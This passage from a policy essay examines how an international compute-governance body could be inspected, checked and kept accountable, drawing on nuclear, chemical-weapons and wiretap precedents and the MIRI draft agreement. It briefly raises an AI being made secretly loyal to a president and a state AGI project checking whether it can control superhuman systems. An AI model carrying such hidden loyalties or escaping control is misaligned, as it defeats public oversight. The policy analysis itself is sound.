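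Inspectors from rival states could replace much of a central inspection staff. Argentina and Brazil, which both once had secret nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency in 1991 that sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants. It has a small permanent staff and borrows its inspectors from the two governments. The agency still works, but the countries had largely made peace before they created it, and the IAEA also inspects their plants.

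Under New START, the United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections of each other's nuclear forces without an international inspectorate. The pandemic halted inspections in March 2020 and they never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. Rivals have a strong motive to inspect each other, but they may shut each other out just when each most needs to know what the other is doing. They also have little reason to protect each other's citizens. A Chinese inspector in Virginia would care about a secret training run, but probably not about an American agency reading Americans' conversations.

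Shared keys work best if their holders worry about different mistakes. From 1958 to 1963, launching an American Thor missile based in Britain required both a British officer's key and an American officer's key. This is weak evidence, because the two countries were allies and nobody tried to launch one in war. The keys to a chip off-switch could be held by a court, a legislature's auditor and a foreign government, among others. These holders would be less likely than five officials from one ministry to be deceived by the same false claim, but they would also refuse more legitimate requests.

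### Courts, auditors and insiders

To get a warrant, officials must explain to an outsider why they want to enter a particular building. This protects people only if the outsider can find out when the explanation is wrong. The secret court that approves American national-security wiretaps rejected 11 of about 34,000 requests between 1979 and 2012, though it had officials amend others. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the requests to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The judges had approved all four requests after hearing only the government's side.

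A compute regulator could avoid much of this problem because the owner of a declared site knows about the inspection and can object. Owners could consent to routine visits as a condition of their licence. Officials would need a warrant to enter an undeclared building, and owners could appeal against fines and closures. These safeguards would cause delays. An owner who learns of a visit a week ahead can't easily move 100,000 chips, but can erase the records of what the chips did.

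Published statistics can reveal a pattern that no single case does. American intelligence agencies report how often the FBI searches foreign-intelligence data for information on Americans. The number fell from about three million in the year to November 2021 to about 57,000 two years later, after the FBI tightened its search rules. Judges had also criticised the searches, so the fall was not due to publication alone. A compute body could publish counts of its inspections, refusals, emergency orders and requests for data. It should delay some of the figures, because a company that knew inspectors would visit 10% of sites this year could work out whether cheating was worth the risk.

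Kokotajlo wants to go much further and publish research logs from frontier data centres as the work happens. He told 80,000 Hours that if government auditors came once a month, a company could cheat between visits. Auditors could also be corrupt, or fail to recognise a dangerous experiment that looked like safety research. Rival companies and academics would be harder to fool. Public logs would also check the government, which might otherwise order a company to make its AI secretly loyal to the president.

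This is a strong argument for publishing as much as possible, but companies would lose most of their trade secrets. A staff member of METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, accepts in *total research transparency would be nice* that the United States would also give up much of its lead over China, and expects a narrower system based on outside auditors. Kokotajlo would be very happy with that if the auditors could check the answers they got. A body could pay several competing auditors and choose which one visits each site at random, so that a company couldn't win over its auditor in advance.

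Insiders can report what auditors miss. The MIRI agreement would protect employees, officials, suppliers and their families from retaliation, cancel secrecy contracts that prevent reporting, and require members to offer asylum. Scher and colleagues included these protections because the nuclear system lacks them. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who told a British newspaper about Israel's nuclear weapons in 1986, spent 18 years in prison after Israeli agents abducted him in Italy. Asylum would not have prevented his abduction, but it might reassure people whose governments are less determined to punish them.

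Rewards also help. Since 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion for tips about financial crimes. Scher and colleagues considered payments but worried that governments would see them as bribes to betray their country. A more serious gap is that the draft protects only people who report violations of the treaty or dangers of human extinction, so an inspector who revealed that colleagues were spying on political opponents might have no protection. Insiders exposed some of the worst abuses that the Church Committee investigated, and a compute body should protect people who report its own abuses as well as those who bring it reports about others.

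### Managed access and limits on data

Inspectors have to learn enough to find a violation, but no more than that. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this trade-off between transparency and security among the main challenges of checking AI agreements, along with the difficulty of proving that something did not happen.

The chemical weapons treaty lets countries protect secrets during inspections through a procedure called managed access. When inspectors arrive on a challenge inspection, the host country may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to whether listed substances are present. It may also let the inspectors see only some of the buildings, which they pick at random. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden does not breach the treaty.

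A data centre could adopt most of these measures by combining random samples of chips with sealed computers that report only mismatches. But logging off the computers would defeat the purpose, because the inspectors are there to check them.

The chemical treaty lets a host delay access for up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country. Chemical traces often last that long, but computer records can be erased in minutes, so the MIRI agreement allows a delay of only 24 hours. During that time, officials may watch the site and search departing vehicles.

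There is little evidence that managed access works in a real dispute. No country requested a challenge inspection in the chemical treaty's first 25 years. The nuclear system has a better example from 2004, when Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant behind panels to protect their design. The IAEA eventually agreed to check the plant without a full view of the centrifuges. The design stayed secret and inspectors could still account for the uranium, though they had to rely more on their instruments.

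The MIRI agreement borrows some of this approach. Inspectors could read a company's training code and data only under supervision. A log would record who looked at what, and inspectors could not take storage devices away. Sensitive sites could have more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors, which Scher and colleagues admit might look unfair to everyone else. But another article requires the Technical Body to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates. A Korean or French company's secrets could therefore reach the two governments whose companies it competes with.

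Deletion rules limit what officials can do with records later. The FBI must delete the details of an approved gun buyer within 24 hours, because Congress did not want a national register of gun owners. Fast deletion also makes mistakes harder to correct. The Government Accountability Office studied next-day deletion in 2002, when the FBI kept the records for up to 90 days. It found that 228 of 235 attempts to recover guns sold by mistake could not have started under that rule.

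How long inspectors should keep compute records depends on the type of record. They need the register of chips permanently. They need a training run's records until they have re-checked a sample, and they may never need a customer's conversations. Kokotajlo suggests auditing software that would search private data for the answer to one question, such as whether someone is a terrorist, and then delete itself. When the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asked whether a would-be dictator could get around this, he replied that governments already collect the data and the tool would only limit its use. He conceded that governments might use the tool as an excuse to collect more. This concession matters because someone in the government would also choose the question.

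### Who could abuse or paralyse the MIRI agreement

The MIRI agreement's Executive Council would begin with only the United States and China and could admit other members. It would act by consensus, giving each member a veto. It would appoint the Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall him or her. Together with a 30-day limit on emergency changes, these rules would, on paper, make everyone accountable to someone.

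| Who | How they could abuse the agreement | How they could paralyse it |
|---|---|---|
| The United States or China alone | Strike a third country's data centre on weak evidence, then block a finding that the attack was unjustified | Veto inspections, the budget or a new Director-General |
| The two together | Amend the treaty without any other country's vote; limit everyone's chip production | Stop paying, since only Council members fund it |
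| Director-General | Tighten thresholds for 30 days at a time; exempt favoured projects | Delay approval of chip transfers |
| American or Chinese inspectors | Demand changes to a rival's training run | Withhold written approval from any run above 10²² FLOP |
| Other member states | Make false accusations | Reject proposed inspectors; leave with 12 months' notice |

The Director-General is less dangerous than the title suggests, because either country could veto most of what he or she did. But nothing in the draft stops the Director-General from reissuing the same emergency change on the 31st day, and a recall would presumably need both countries' agreement, so either one could protect a Director-General it liked. The draft should bar repeated emergency orders on the same facts and specify whether a veto takes effect during the first 30 days.

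The greater weakness is that the two countries most able to build superintelligence would judge their own compliance. A challenge inspection needs the Council's consensus, so the United States could not get one in China unless China agreed. Under the chemical weapons treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The equivalent for a two-member Council would be to let an inspection go ahead unless both members object. Each country might then use inspections to spy on the other's military sites, but the MIRI draft already limits inspections to 20 a year in any one country, and managed access would protect some of the secrets.

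Scher and colleagues accept the vetoes because neither country would join without them. They also expect each country to check the other's compliance independently, through its own intelligence agencies and its inspectors in declared data centres. If one country found a violation this way, it could act without the Council. This gives the agreement some protection against a deadlock over evidence, but the last resort would be to attack a nuclear power.

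The rest of the world would face the risk that the United States and China abuse their power together. Other countries could take part in Council debates by invitation and recommend amendments, but not vote. A country that left would have to give up its large chip clusters and could still face military action if it pursued dangerous AI. Adding seats would make the Council fairer but slower. If each member had a 10% chance of blocking a good decision, independently of the others, two members would pass it 81% of the time, five would pass it 59% of the time, and ten only 35%. A Council of ten would probably need majority voting, which both countries would probably refuse.

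### Plan A's missing referee

Plan A has no council or technical body of this kind. In the scenario, the world bans a practice when "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" considers it unsafe. Astral Codex Ten describes countries other than the two powers as observers who sort of vote but not really.

The LessWrong critic who objected to Plan A's lack of a dispute procedure suspects that the omission was deliberate, because any procedure that suited the United States would tend not to suit China, and neither would let a third country cast the deciding vote. The critic also sees no reason why bargaining power would produce wise decisions. A member of the AI Futures Project replied, inviting better designs but standing by the plan. The critic answered that leaders might refuse to sign, since mutually assured compute destruction would expose their economy to a rival whose next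 leader might be unstable.

The World Trade Organization, the critic's model, is a mixed example. Its appeals court has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A powerful member can disable a court as easily as a council, and the MIRI agreement's Director-General would face the same risk.

A written procedure can settle what happens while two superpowers disagree, even though it can't force them to agree. In Plan A's example of the Chinese breakthrough, the company could presumably carry on while the presidents argued. If the deal let either side pause a disputed method for 60 days while experts from both countries published a report, the presidents would at least be arguing about evidence, with the experiment stopped. Either side might use these pauses to slow the other's companies, so each side would need a yearly limit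 on them.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Plan A also treats Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as minor complications, although their companies and governments have their own interests and bargaining power. The objection applies to the MIRI agreement as well. The Netherlands could demand a lot in return for ASML's cooperation, possibly including a vote.

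Kokotajlo sees the domestic gap too. He told 80,000 Hours that he would like an American law that let the government stop an intelligence explosion but had the Supreme Court or a congressional committee oversee the president's decisions. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and negotiate with China afterwards. That order would help accountability because courts and legislators could test the rules at home before a treaty made them hard to change.

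### Existing institutions and a government AI project

The Institute for Progress would rather avoid a powerful new regulator for now. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues set five tests for any measure. It should target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, not slow the spread of existing AI, be worth having even if the feared risks never appear, not penalise the more careful companies and countries, and not create a new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies.

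They are unsure whether governments should slow AI at all. If it becomes necessary, they would set the danger thresholds in advance and give companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research. For now, they want companies to share general scientific information voluntarily and to be legally required to share only information about managing risks. One bill they discuss, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and to send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI.

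This is a sensible starting point because it would take few staff and add little coercive power. But the fifth test covers only new institutions, and the Commerce Department, which already exists, shut down Anthropic's models by private letter. Giving it confidential risk reports without limiting that power would give a future Secretary more information to use in such letters. With a 72-hour deadline, officials would also usually learn of an incident after it was over.

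A government that built advanced AI itself would be the hardest case for accountability, because the regulator and the developer would have the same boss. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a scenario where the US government takes direct control of AGI development. It proposes requiring staff to report regularly to their superiors, separating the people who monitor risks from those who manage them, and planning how to stop insiders from using the project to seize power. It also proposes that the project keep checking whether it can control systems smarter than people, and stay able to abandon rapid development if it can't.

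These checks would help against careless or disloyal managers, but much less against a president who wanted to misuse the project, because the monitors and the managers would both ultimately answer to the president. At least one monitor should therefore report directly to Congress or a court and have access to the AI systems' training records. Secrecy would still weaken this check, because the committee could learn of a problem it was forbidden to describe in public.

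### When a run must be stopped within hours

A large data centre can pass a compute limit before a slow review ends. Suppose a company secretly starts a forbidden training run at midnight on 100,000 H100s. At half speed, the run will reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 5.6 hours. Monitoring software raises an alarm at 00:30, and by 01:00 a duty officer has called the site and received no good explanation. If three key-holders approve a shutdown by 02:00, the run stops a little over a third of the way to the limit. If a judge must first hear both sides at 10:00, the run will have passed the limit more than four hours earlier, and the company will have had time to copy the model.

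The MIRI agreement's procedure for disputes between countries is far slower. The accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain. In five days the same chips could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as it took to train GPT-4. The procedure is meant to be fast enough for countries to wait before using force, but it is too slow for a site that size.

A compute body could follow American wiretapping law, which lets the Attorney General authorise a national-security wiretap immediately in an emergency but requires an application to the court within seven days. The body could pause a training run immediately for up to 72 hours, after which the run would resume unless a judge extended the order. The judge would hear from both the body and the owner. A pause is reversible because the owner can save the partly trained model and continue later, but officials should need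 a full hearing before deleting a model or destroying chips.

At $2.50 per chip-hour, pausing 100,000 H100s for 72 hours would waste $18 million of computing. Even if only one alarm in a hundred were real, the pauses would be worthwhile if stopping the one dangerous run prevented more than $1.8 billion of harm. Most people who fear superintelligence would put the harm far above that, but a register filed late or a broken camera would not cause harm on that scale. The emergency power to pause runs should therefore apply only to those that could break the main training ban.

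The government should also pay compensation for its mistakes. One false alarm a month at a site this large would cost about $216 million a year, roughly as much as the IAEA spends on safeguards. This expense would give the body a strong reason to improve its software. It might also make officials hesitate when an alarm was real, so the money should come from a general fund rather than the inspectors' budget.

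Under such a rule, the June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's models would have gone before a judge by Monday 15 June. The government would have had to produce its technical evidence then, instead of keeping the models offline for 18 days without a ruling. Officials could still abuse the power by ordering a new pause every 72 hours unless the law required new evidence each time.

Prior approval would remove much of the need for haste. If chips at the largest sites could start a big run only with a signed licence, officials could take a week to review the application while nothing dangerous was happening. The company would bear the cost of the delay, so the law should set a deadline for decisions and allow appeals against refusals. This works only for chips whose owners cannot bypass the licence. Until such hardware exists, somebody has to be on duty at night with the authority to stop a run, and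 a judge has to be available soon afterwards.
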